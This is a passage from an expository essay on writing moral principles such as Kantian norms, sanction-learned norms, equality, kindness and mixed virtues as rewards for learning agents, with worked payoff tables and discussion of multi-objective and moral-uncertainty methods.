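| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

With these payoffs, cooperating earns more than defecting when κ is above 0.5, whether the other player cooperates or defects. This contradicts *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020), which states that such a player behaves selfishly in the Prisoner's Dilemma unless κ is exactly 1.

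At κ = 0.75, the numbers are the same as for the prosocial agent that cares equally about both players. We therefore cannot tell from the Prisoner's Dilemma whether an agent cares about the other player or about what would happen if everyone did the same. We can tell from the altered game, in which exploiting the other player earns 7 points. There, a utilitarian agent defects against a cooperator, while an agent with κ = 1 cooperates because it compares only the 3 points it would get if both cooperated with the 2 it would get if both defected. It ignores the payoff for exploiting because two players cannot exploit each other at the same time.

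This protection for the potential loser disappears if the agent may choose its move at random. Suppose both players defect with probability p. In the altered game each then earns 3 + 2p − 3p² on average, which peaks at 3.33 when p = 1/3. An agent with κ = 1 should therefore defect a third of the time. Its behaviour depends on whether the designer counts "defect with probability 1/3" as something everyone could do. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made a similar complaint about Kant in 1958. She argued that an act fits many descriptions, and that Kant's test is useless until somebody says which description to universalise.

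In slides from 2012, Alger and Weibull describe the moral part of the formula as in line with Kant's categorical imperative. The resemblance is partial, because Kant's test is whether a rule would undermine itself if everyone followed it, while the formula ranks rules by the payoffs they would produce. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes that if the payoffs are sums of money, these preferences still depend only on outcomes. The formula is probably closest to rule consequentialism, which judges an act by the rule it falls under and the rule by the results of its general acceptance.

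The formula also requires a symmetric game, in which everyone has the same options and payoffs, because otherwise it is unclear what "the same act" means. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) extends the formula to larger groups by assuming that each other player switches to the agent's strategy with probability κ.

Alger and Weibull give an evolutionary answer to how large κ should be. The stable degree of morality equals the degree to which players tend to meet others of their own type, so if players meet at random, selfishness prevails. A designer need not use the value that evolution would favor. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to fine-tune a language model.

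### Norms learned from punishment

In both designs, a person decides the norm before training begins. Real societies have far too many norms to specify this way, and their norms differ from place to place. Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that sanctions are decisive in enforcing norms, but the deontological agent's penalty comes from the designer's formula rather than from other players.

Some researchers therefore define norms by sanctions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines a behaviour as normative if a community's conventional patterns of approval and disapproval encourage it or discourage the alternative. A program could then learn a norm by observing who gets punished for what.

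Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that do this. Each can zap others nearby. A first zap freezes its target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards costs the target 10 points and removes it from the game for another 25. All agents can see the record of who zapped whom and who had the chance but held back. From this record each trains a classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates how likely the group is to punish the individual in it. The agent's reward then has a norm-based part:

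R = game reward + a, if the agent punishes someone whom the group would probably punish

R = game reward − b, if the agent punishes someone whom the group would probably leave alone

R = game reward otherwise

In the main experiments, b was twice as large as a. The extra terms reward agents for enforcing the norm but not directly for obeying it. Agents learn to obey because being zapped reduces their reward.

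In one test, 16 agents live in a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. But half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and all earn more by eating than by planting. Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, which makes free riders easy to spot.

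Over 20 training runs, groups that learned norms raised the average share of the most common colour above 50%. They also earned more reward than groups without the classifier, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments. They zapped about as often as before, so the gain must have come from a change in whom they zapped.

The norm the group enforced depended on chance events early in training. In some runs the agents happened to plant a lot of blue and punish those who did not, and the group then settled on blue, even though every agent preferred one of the other colours. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose and then fell if the classifier kept learning throughout. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once agents stop committing an offence, the classifier gets no more examples of it and may stop recognising it as an offence. They therefore stopped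 training the classifier at a fixed point, which also prevents it from learning any later change in the norm.

Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents have difficulty learning from the punishment of others. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains that a sanction informs everyone who sees or hears of it, while a reward informs only the agent that receives it.

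Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty in *NormGym* by sending a newcomer into simulated cafés and shops whose regulars follow a hidden rule, such as leaving by a particular door. They made up 50 arbitrary rules so that no program could know them in advance. The newcomer's reward is its task reward minus a fixed penalty for each sanction.

Deep Q-learning agents, which replace the table with a neural network, trained for a million steps on each rule. Depending on the type of network, they finished the task without breaking the rule in only 8.0% or 12.7% of tests. With the penalties switched off, one of them finished the task every time.

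Language models did better, although they had no reward training and only 200 steps to work out the rule from a record of events. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the rule, it succeeded in 90.7%. The best human performances on a sample of the rules averaged 88%.

The models learned mostly from their own punishments. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It watched others break this supposed rule 173 times without punishment and changed its mind only after it was punished itself. Most human participants reported relying on what happened to others, either alone or together with their own mistakes.

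A newcomer can also mistake a habit for a norm. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a group of language models shared its answers only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". When the group also had quirks that nobody enforced, newcomers copied those too, and the better they followed the rule, the more they copied. They continued even when copying left them worse off. A reward for doing what everyone does would not correct this, because a quirk differs from a norm in what happens to those who depart from it.

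### When obeying a norm does harm

The deontological agent's rule illustrates the worry about blind obedience to a narrow norm. If an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma alternates between cooperating and defecting, the agent must cooperate after each round in which the opponent cooperates, which is when the opponent defects. If the agent also cooperates in the rounds where it is free to choose, it averages 2 points a round and the opponent averages 3.5.

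The rule can also harm outsiders. Suppose the two players are sellers who have agreed to keep prices high, and defecting means charging less. The rule then forbids an agent to undercut a partner who has kept to the agreement, so customers pay more. A utilitarian reward that counts only the sellers' payoffs has the same flaw, but its designer can fix it by adding the customers' payoffs to the sum. The deontological reward doesn't sum payoffs, so its designer would need a different rule.

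One reply is that these cases count only against badly written norms. The designer could add an exception for agreements that hurt third parties, or make the agent remember more rounds. Either change enlarges the agent's state, which must contain whatever the norm depends on. Remembering two rounds instead of one raises the number of states from 4 to 16, and remembering three raises it to 64. The designer also has to foresee the exceptions, which, according to the objection, people fail to do.

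Others defend obedience itself. They argue that an agent that breaks a norm whenever it expects a better result is only as good as its predictions, so nobody can rely on it. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart thought it irrational to keep a rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good, and called this rule worship. The case for strict obedience is weak in a game with four known payoffs, where predictions are easy. It is stronger where consequences are hard to foresee, but the 2023 experiments did not test the rule in such conditions.

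Norms that an agent learns from its community can be as harmful as written ones, even though the community can correct them as it goes. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. *Normative Modules* (2024), whose agents learn which institution's verdicts the others treat as authoritative, warns that agents could use such learning for antisocial ends.

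Someone must also choose which community's norms the reward reflects. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) adds a reward for normative behaviour to the task reward and tests it in simulated worlds. The paper describes these worlds as tuned to Western ideals and offers them as templates for societies with other norms.

Wynn and colleagues regard arbitrary norms, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, as essential to keeping a whole system of norms stable. For a rule about greetings or which side of the road to drive on, a newcomer needs to know only what the community enforces. But if the community punishes people for marrying outside their caste, the newcomer can learn from the sanctions what is risky, not whether the rule is just.

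## How is a single virtue written as a reward?

The deontological agent's rule is one that a society might enforce. Tennant and colleagues give two other agents a principle that they attribute to the agent's own character, and they call these principles virtues. The first is equality:

R = 1 − (difference between the two payoffs) / (sum of the two payoffs)

The second is kindness:

R = ξ if the agent cooperates

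R = 0 if the agent defects

As before, ξ is 5.

### Equality as a reward for matching

The equality formula is a two-player version of the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It returns 1 if both players get the same payoff and 0 if one of them gets everything. When one player exploits the other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are 4 and 1, so the reward is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

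| Game | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, other defects | Agent defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The equality agent gets the full reward whenever it makes the same move as the other player, so it should cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. If it is unsure what the other player will do, it should make the move the other player is more likely to make. Neither move is better against an opponent that moves at random, and Tennant and colleagues found that their agent also ended up moving at random against such an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

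An equality reward is the same whether both players do well or both do badly. In the Stag Hunt, players get 5 each if they hunt together and 2 each if they desert each other, but the equality reward is 1 in both cases. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, endless cooperation and endless defection both give a return of 10, the highest possible. Two equality agents that have settled on defecting therefore can't increase their return by changing, whatever the discount factor.

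In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the agent can even earn a higher reward by making both players worse off. If the other player holds back and the agent volunteers, the agent gets 2 and the other player gets 5. If both hold back, each gets 1. By holding back, the agent loses 1 point and the other player loses 4, but the agent's reward rises from 0.57 to 1. This is a purer case of levelling down than that of the apple-destroying agents, which lost no apples of their own. Because an inequity-averse agent's reward also includes its own payoff, it would volunteer if its dislike of being behind (e) was below 1/3.

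The formula also gives the exploiter and the victim the same 0.4. Most people would say that only one of them had acted unfairly.

Taking turns earns a poor reward as well. If two players in the Volunteer's Dilemma take turns volunteering, each has 7 points after two rounds, compared with 2 points each if nobody volunteers. But the reward is based on equality within each round, so the agent gets 0.57 per round for taking turns and 1 per round for mutual defection. Calculating equality from running totals would largely solve this problem.

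A less obvious weakness is that the formula depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale. Suppose the designer subtracts 5 from every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps to record years in prison as losses. A selfish or utilitarian agent should still act as before. But when one player exploits the other, the payoffs are now −1 and −4, and the equality reward is 1 − 3/(−5) = 1.6. Matching moves still earn 1, so the equality agent should now do the opposite of whatever the other player does. The formula measures equality only if no payoff is negative and at least one is above zero, as in all the games that Tennant and colleagues use.

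### Kindness as a fixed rule

The kindness reward is 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, regardless of the game or what the other player does. But the good that cooperating does and the sacrifice it requires vary between these situations. The next table compares cooperating with defecting in each one.

| Game | Other player's move | Effect of cooperating on the other player | Effect on the agent | Kindness reward |
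|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperates | Gains 2 | Loses 1 | 5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defects | Gains 2 | Loses 1 | 5 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Cooperates | Gains 2 | Loses 1 | 5 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Defects | Gains 4 | Gains 1 | 5 |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperates | Gains 4 | Gains 1 | 5 |
| Stag Hunt | Defects | Gains 2 | Loses 1 | 5 |

In two of the six situations, cooperating is also the best move for a selfish player, so choosing it takes no kindness. The kind agent still earns 5 points for it. It also earns 5 points for helping a player who has exploited it a thousand times, or one who already has far more than it does.

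The agent does not need any information about the other player. If it always cooperates, its return is 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. With enough training, its learning table would approach 50 for cooperating and 45 for defecting in all four states, so two entries could replace the table's eight without changing the agent's behavior.

The kindness reward is close to the deontological agent's. Subtracting 5 from both of its values gives 0 for cooperating and −5 for defecting, and the best policy stays the same because every policy loses the same amount in each round. The result is the deontological reward without the condition that the other player cooperated in the previous round, so the kind agent follows a stricter norm, "never defect".

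Whether obeying this norm is kind depends on what the moves in the game represent. If the players are sellers fixing prices, for example, cooperating is kind to the other seller but unkind to the customers.

### What the internal source adds

Equality is thus a measure of outcomes, and Tennant and colleagues use the same formula to measure how equal the payoffs were for all their agents. Kindness is a norm of conduct, so "virtue" here describes only where the principle is supposed to come from.

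In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) list a preference for equality as a consequence-based type in its own right, and add that virtue ethics can build on the other types. This is reasonable, because a fair person has to care about something in particular, such as how people divide a cake or whether they keep to an agreement, so we should expect a formula for fairness to refer to results or conduct.

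For Tennant and colleagues, the key feature of virtue ethics is that one agent can have several virtues and that agents can weigh them differently. An agent with a single virtue therefore lacks this feature. Only their mixed agent, which combines equality with kindness, has it.

The label "virtue" is harder to defend for two agents in the 2024 study. Tennant and colleagues reverse both formulas to create a Virtue-Inequality agent, which earns more when the payoffs are further apart, and a Virtue-Aggression agent, which earns ξ for defecting against anyone. They class both agents as antisocial but still list the agents' principles as internal. "Virtue" can then mean only a trait, good or bad, that the designer attributes to the agent. Aristotle used the word for excellences of character and held that some traits, such as spite and envy, are bad in any amount.

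An internal source could make a difference if the designer moved the agent to another society, because a principle that comes from character should stay the same there, while one that comes from society should change. The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues come close to having an external source, because their reward depends on what the group around them punishes. The deontological agent's penalty, however, would stay the same in a society that admired betrayal, so its principle is no more external than the kind agent's.

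### Support from moral psychology

Tennant and colleagues take fairness and care as examples of virtues from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of how moralities differ and what they share, and why. Haidt and Joseph (2004) argued in *Intuitive ethics* that people are born prepared to have certain moral intuitions, from which cultures develop different virtues. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) proposes care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity as the foundations, each paired with its opposite, such as harm or cheating. The theory compares them to taste receptors, since everyone has the same few even though cuisines vary enormously.

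The theory gives some support for rewarding equality and kindness separately. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that all morality develops from a sense of justice, and dismissed Aristotle's list as a "bag of virtues". Carol Gilligan replied that an ethic of care could not be derived from an ethic of justice, and according to Graham and colleagues, Kohlberg eventually accepted this. If Graham and colleagues are right that morality has several foundations, a designer should not expect one virtue to replace all the others.

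It gives much less support for the distinction between internal and external sources. Graham and colleagues compare the moral mind to a book whose first draft is innate and is revised by experience. They cite an experiment on young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. After watching a video of an adult reacting fearfully to a toy snake, the young monkeys feared it too, but a similar video about flowers had no effect. The fear depended both on what they had seen and on a readiness to learn it. If human fairness develops similarly, it comes partly from within and partly from society. Loyalty and respect for authority are also among the foundations, so a disposition to follow the group's rules would be as internal as kindness.

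Fairness in this theory also differs from what the equality agent values. Graham and colleagues link it to pleasure at fair exchanges and displeasure at cheaters, and before 2012 they called this foundation "fairness/reciprocity". The deontological agent, which loses points for defecting against a cooperator, is closer to this idea of fairness than the equality agent, which gets the same reward whether it cheats or is cheated.

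Graham and colleagues call their project "descriptive, not normative". They want to explain which concerns people have, and they leave open which are good. A designer can therefore use the theory to find candidate virtues, but not to show that a candidate is worth rewarding.

### Virtue as the right amount

Aristotle's account creates a more serious difficulty for a fixed kindness reward. In his doctrine of the mean, a virtue lies between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency. Courage lies between recklessness and cowardice, and generosity between wastefulness and stinginess. The mean depends on the person and is not simply the arithmetical midpoint. In Aristotle's example, ten pounds of food may be too much for an athlete and two pounds too little, but it does not follow that the trainer should prescribe six, which would be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner.

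Generosity varies in the same way. Aristotle's generous person gives the right amount to the right people at the right time, and the right amount depends on what the giver can afford. A small gift from a poor person can be more generous than a large one from a rich person. The kindness reward discourages the vice of deficiency, giving too little, because defecting earns nothing. It doesn't discourage the vice of excess, giving too much, so an agent that gives everything to a partner who exploits it gets the highest possible return.

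The games are part of the problem. They allow only two moves, so an agent cannot cooperate partially. It can reach the mean between too little and too much cooperation only by choosing when to cooperate and with whom, and a reward that is the same for every act of cooperation gives it no incentive to do so.

One response is to require less of a machine's virtues than of a person's. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) argues that an artificial virtue need not involve emotion or consciousness and that designers can define it for a particular application. For example, bravery in a search-and-rescue robot might be a disposition to balance taking risks against playing it safe. This drops Aristotle's requirements about feelings but keeps his idea of virtue as a mean between extremes, so the robot still has to judge how much risk a given rescue is worth.

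Stenseke's *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) takes more of the situation into account than the kindness reward does. Its simulated agents can beg for food or call for help when drowning, and others can respond with generosity or courage. Each virtue has a weight that learning can change. If the weight is positive, the agent performs the act on the side of excess, and if it is negative, the act on the side of deficiency. The agent's type determines what strengthens or weakens a virtue. Some agents learn from praise and blame, so rescuing others strengthens their courage. Agents that aim at their own survival learn to stop attempting rescues. The virtue is therefore separate from the reward that shapes it, unlike in the formulas of Tennant and colleagues. But for each virtue, the agent still performs one of two opposite acts, with no intermediate act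 to represent the mean.

Many philosophers think that finding the mean takes something like perception. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, counts perceiving, feeling and desiring appropriately as part of an Aristotelian virtue. Lacewing says that a similar idea, originally from the philosopher John McDowell, is central to understanding virtues as skills. On this view, a kind person notices that a friend's cheerful message is a request for company. The kindness reward doesn't require the agent to notice anything, because the right move is always the same.

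Tennant and colleagues accept that their rewards simplify the theories, but reply that the theories also simplify human life and have still been useful for centuries. That is a good defence of simple models in general. It is weaker here because Aristotle's theory relies on the judgment of whoever applies it to settle the details, and the kindness formula removes the need for that judgment.

### What a more discerning kindness would need

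A first improvement would be to reward kind acts according to the good they do and the sacrifice they require. If the agent cooperates, it could get:

R = n × other player's gain − agent's loss

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 2n − 1, where n is how badly the other player needs help, and defecting earns 0. The agent should therefore help only if n is above 0.5.

This makes the reward depend on need and loss, but the more closely a kindness reward follows the effects of an act, the more it resembles a consequence-based reward. If n is always 1, the gap between the rewards for cooperating and defecting is the same as the utilitarian agent's in every situation in all three games. When the other player cooperates, for example, the gap is 1 point in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 5 points in the Stag Hunt. The agent also no longer fully controls its moral reward, because in two of the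 games the gain and the loss depend on what the other player does in the same round.

A reward closer to Aristotle's account would let the agent choose how much to give and penalise it for giving too much as well as too little:

R = −|amount given − right amount|

If the right gift to a hungry stranger is 4 apples, the agent would lose 4 points for giving none and 6 for giving 10. If the stranger has plenty to eat, the right gift may be 0. McKee and colleagues' reward for social value orientation is similar in that agents lose reward for being above or below a target angle, but each agent's target stays the same whoever it meets.

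The right amount is hard to calculate because it would have to depend at least on what the recipient has, what the agent can spare, how the recipient has behaved, and whether somebody else is about to help. The 2023 agents see only the two moves of the previous round, so they cannot tell a starving player from a rich one. Adding three levels of need and three levels of the agent's own means would increase the number of states from 4 to 36. The agent would also need reliable information about need, since players can ask for help when they don't need it.

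Even with all this information, someone would still have to specify which gift is right in each case. Aristotle said it is the one a person of practical wisdom would choose, but he offered no formula for finding it. A designer could write out the answers for a narrow task, or train a program on the choices of people with good judgment, which requires deciding who those people are. Vishwanath and colleagues would leave the reward function unchanged and use policy regularisation, which adds a separate term to the training objective to steer the policy towards preferred behaviour. This could steer an agent towards helping 70% of the time, but the agent would be generous only if it helped in the right cases.

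## What changes when several virtues share one reward?

The mixed agent of Tennant and colleagues has a reward that adds together the equality and kindness rewards:

R = β × equality + (1 − β) if the agent cooperates

R = β × equality if the agent defects

The mixing weight β (beta) is the share given to equality. It runs from 0, for an agent that values only kindness, to 1, for an agent that values only equality. Tennant and colleagues scaled kindness down from 5 to 1 to match the range of the equality reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula gives these rewards:

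| β | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, other defects | Agent defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

Cooperating with a cooperator earns 1 however the two virtues are weighted, and defecting against one never earns more than 0.4. The virtues conflict only when the other player defects, because cooperating then earns more under kindness and defecting earns more under equality.

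### Why add the rewards together?

Tennant and colleagues chose a linear mix of the two rewards because either value of one can occur with either value of the other. For example, an agent that cooperates may end up with the same payoff as the other player or a lower one.

This shows that neither reward can be worked out from the other, but adding them also requires equality to be worth just as much when the agent has been unkind as when it has been kind. Two players who have just betrayed each other get full credit for being equal, though many people would give them less. Aristotle thought that nobody can fully have one virtue of character without practical wisdom, and that anyone with practical wisdom has the other virtues too. If he was right, the credit an act deserves for one virtue may depend on the others, and fixed weights can't capture that.

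### The weight at which the agent should change

The equality weight β at which the agent should stop cooperating with a defector follows from Tennant and colleagues' formula and payoffs, though they do not calculate it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a defector gives an equality reward of 0.4 and a kindness reward of 1, so the total is 0.4β + (1 − β) = 1 − 0.6β. Defecting gives full equality and no kindness, for a total of β. The two totals are equal when 1 − 0.6β = β, or β = 0.625. The agent should cooperate with a defector below this weight and defect above it.

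The switching point is the same in the Stag Hunt, where the equality reward for exploitation is also 0.4. In the Volunteer's Dilemma that reward is 0.57, so the switching point is 0.70. Against an opponent that always defects, the discount factor makes no difference, because the agent's actions don't change the opponent's later moves.

In the main experiments β was 0.5, and the mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the kind agent in all three games. This matches the calculation, since 0.5 is below all the switching points. In an appendix, Tennant and colleagues trained the agent against a selfish opponent with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They report that only weights above 0.8 protected it from exploitation, and that it then behaved essentially like the equality agent. But the only weight they tried above 0.8 was 1, which removes kindness from the formula and makes the agent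 identical to the equality agent.

The calculated and experimental results therefore differ only at β = 0.8, where the calculation has the agent already defecting against a steady defector. The paper does not explain the difference.

One possible cause is that the selfish opponent starts training by moving at random, so at first it cooperates about half the time. If it defects with probability q, the mixed agent's expected reward is 1 − 0.6βq for cooperating and 0.4β + 0.6βq for defecting. With β = 0.8, defecting is better only if q is above 0.71. Even an opponent that defects whenever it isn't moving at random reaches this level only after about 4,200 of the 10,000 rounds.

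Slow learning could then hide the change. At β = 0.8, defecting against a defector earns 0.28 more per round than cooperating. But the agent chooses by comparing the estimates of long-run returns in its learning table, which are around 8 here. If the estimate for the state that follows defection were too low by a little over 0.3, cooperating would still look better. Slow learning did affect the equality agent, which in some runs had not finished learning after 10,000 rounds.

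The reported result would also fit a kindness reward left at its original size of 5, which would put the switch at 0.89 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.92 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The paper says that kindness was scaled, so this is only a reason to check. Longer training with weights such as 0.7 and 0.9 would help settle the question.

Those weights are also worth testing because they should produce an agent that is hard to exploit but still quick to cooperate, as one might hope from mixing the two virtues. At β = 0.8, the agent should cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, as the equality agent does. But it gets 1 for mutual cooperation and only 0.8 for mutual defection, whereas the equality agent gets 1 for both. By the calculation above, it should cooperate with anyone who cooperates at least 29% of the time.

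### Why equal weights do not mean equal influence

At β = 0.5, both virtues have the same weight and are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, but the kindness reward determines every move. This is because cooperating changes the kindness reward by a full point, while against a defector it changes the equality reward by only 0.6. The equality reward changes less because it never falls to 0 in these games.

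A virtue's influence on a choice depends on how much its reward differs between the available acts. A virtue that gives the same reward for every act has no influence, even if it has 99% of the weight.

A designer could rescale the equality reward so that its lowest value in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.4, becomes 0. The switch would then come at exactly 0.5. The same adjustment would be wrong for the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the lowest value is 0.57. The designer would have to equalize the virtues' influence separately for each game or, in a more varied environment, for each kind of situation.

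### Keeping the virtues apart

After the formula adds the two virtues, the agent receives only the total. A reward of 0.7 could come from full kindness and poor equality, or from another mixture. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that a single reward number lets an act be morally good in only one respect. In one of their examples, you can either save a drowning child or keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner. You should save the child, but the promise still counts, so you owe your friend an apology. A total reward can rank the two acts correctly without recording that a promise was broken.

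A vector reward gives each virtue its own number, and therefore its own return. Against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent would get an (equality, kindness) reward of (0.4, 1) for cooperating and (1, 0) for defecting. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that such returns give only a partial ordering of policies. If one policy is kinder and another produces more equality, the returns alone do not determine which is better.

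Several objectives together do rule out some policies. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, so improving it on one objective always makes it worse on another.

Somebody still has to choose among the Pareto-optimal policies, as Ghasemi and Crowley concede. Roijers and colleagues describe two situations in which it helps to delay this choice until after training. In one, the right weights are not yet known. For example, a transport system might have to balance delays against pollution when the price of pollution permits changes daily. In the other, people cannot state their weights but could choose if they saw the actual alternatives. Moral values seem to belong here,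 since few people could say how many units of equality a unit of kindness is worth. Ghasemi and Crowley recommend one reward component for each virtue, partly because this keeps such trade-offs visible.

### Compromises that no weight can reach

The usual alternative is scalarisation, which turns the vector into one number. The mixed-virtue formula is a linear scalarisation because it multiplies each component by a weight and adds the results. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), linear rules are still by far the most popular for problems with several objectives.

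A designer who doesn't know the right weight might train one agent for each of many weights and pick the best. This can miss good policies. Suppose that three policies have these returns:

| Policy | Equality | Kindness | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three are Pareto-optimal, but only C scores above zero on both virtues. C's weighted total is 4 for any weight β. Policy A scores 10β, so C beats A only if β is below 0.4. Policy B scores 10 × (1 − β), so C beats B only if β is above 0.6. No weight meets both conditions, so training on the weighted sum will never favour C.

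On a graph with one virtue on each axis, a rubber band stretched around all the policies would trace the edge of their convex hull. Linear weights can pick out only policies on that edge. The straight line from A to B passes through (5, 5), so C lies inside the hull. If C's returns were (6, 6), it would lie outside that line and be chosen for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, note the same limit for ethical rewards in a survival game, where they compare linear weights with a budget of violations for each episode.

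An agent could also toss a coin between A and B before each run. It would average 5 for each virtue, which is better than C on both. If such policies are allowed, C is no longer Pareto-optimal, and Qiu and colleagues cite a proof that linear weights can then find every Pareto-optimal policy. But the designer has less control over which one training produces. In this example, A, B and every random mixture of them score 5 at equal weights, so the reward does not favor the even mixture over A alone. The coin toss is also a doubtful moral compromise, because the agent still ignores one of the virtues in every run.

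The mixed-virtue agent has a mild form of this problem, because no weight gives it a reason to cooperate with a steady defector only half the time. Cooperating every other round would average 0.7 for equality and 0.5 for kindness, exactly halfway between the scores for always cooperating and always defecting. At β = 0.625 all three policies tie, and at any other weight one of the two extremes is best.

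Qiu and colleagues favour a different rule, Tchebycheff scalarisation. For each objective, it measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable return and multiplies that shortfall by a weight. The best policy is the one whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, so C is best if the agent must choose one of the three. The rule resembles maximin, but it compares virtues instead of people.

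Rules of this kind are harder to learn from. Suppose an agent earns (1, 0) in one round and (0, 1) in the next, and is scored on whichever virtue has fared worse. It scores 0 in each round, but 1 on its totals, which are (1, 1). Roijers and colleagues explain that standard methods such as Q-learning assume that the return is a sum of rewards, which can fail if the scalarisation is not linear. The agent may then have to track how much of each virtue it has already shown, which can greatly increase the number of states.

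### Letting moral theories vote

In work on moral uncertainty, a weight represents a credence, meaning how likely a moral theory is to be correct, rather than the importance of a virtue. For example, someone might be 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology and want a machine to act on both.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, start with the obvious method of multiplying each theory's reward by its credence and adding the results. This has the same form as the mixed-virtue reward and the same problem with scale. They test this method on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for several people and the agent can divert it onto a track where it will hit one. Their utilitarian theory subtracts a point for each person harmed. Their deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so diverting the trolley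 scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

With five people on the main track, the agent should divert the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.2. If diverting scores −10 on the deontological theory, that threshold rises to 0.71. The deontological theory ranks the two acts the same way in both cases and provides no basis for choosing the size of the penalty. That size can decide the outcome here, although it made no difference to the deontological agent of 2023.

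Ecoffet and Lehman propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its numbers. They call this principle proportional say and try two ways of implementing it.

In Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes for the whole episode and its own learning program, which votes for or against each available act. Votes are weighted by the theory's credence, and the agent takes the act with the highest total. This removes the problem of scale but leads to tactical voting. In a single trolley problem, both programs used all their votes, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, the programs saved some votes in case the second mattered more, and the number of people then affected the result.

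Nash voting also failed to find a compromise. In another version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it onto two people, or do nothing. Pushing ranked first under the utilitarian theory, and doing nothing ranked first under the deontological theory. When more than two people were on the main track, diverting the trolley ranked second under both theories, but the agent almost never did this under Nash voting.

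The other method, variance voting, prevents tactics by calculating the votes directly from each theory's estimated returns:

vote for an act = credence × (return from the act − average return over all acts) / typical spread of returns

The spread is the standard deviation across the available acts, based on the situations the agent meets. Dividing by it removes the effect of scale, so multiplying all of a theory's numbers by 10 does not change the result. In the experiments, variance voting accounted for the number of people at risk and chose the compromise when the two credences were fairly close. Applied to equality and kindness against a steady defector, it would put the switch at β = 0.5, because it corrects for how much each virtue's reward differs between the acts.

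Its weakness appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that scored −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological theory. The agent never chose it, yet it diverted the trolley less often than before. The −300 score makes the utilitarian spread so wide that the difference between one death and five becomes very small by comparison. In a version reduced to a single decision with one to ten people on the track, adding doomsday raises the credence in utilitarianism needed to save five people from about 0.57 to about 0.89. Removing options that every theory rejects would help here, but not if some theory with a tiny credence favoured doomsday.

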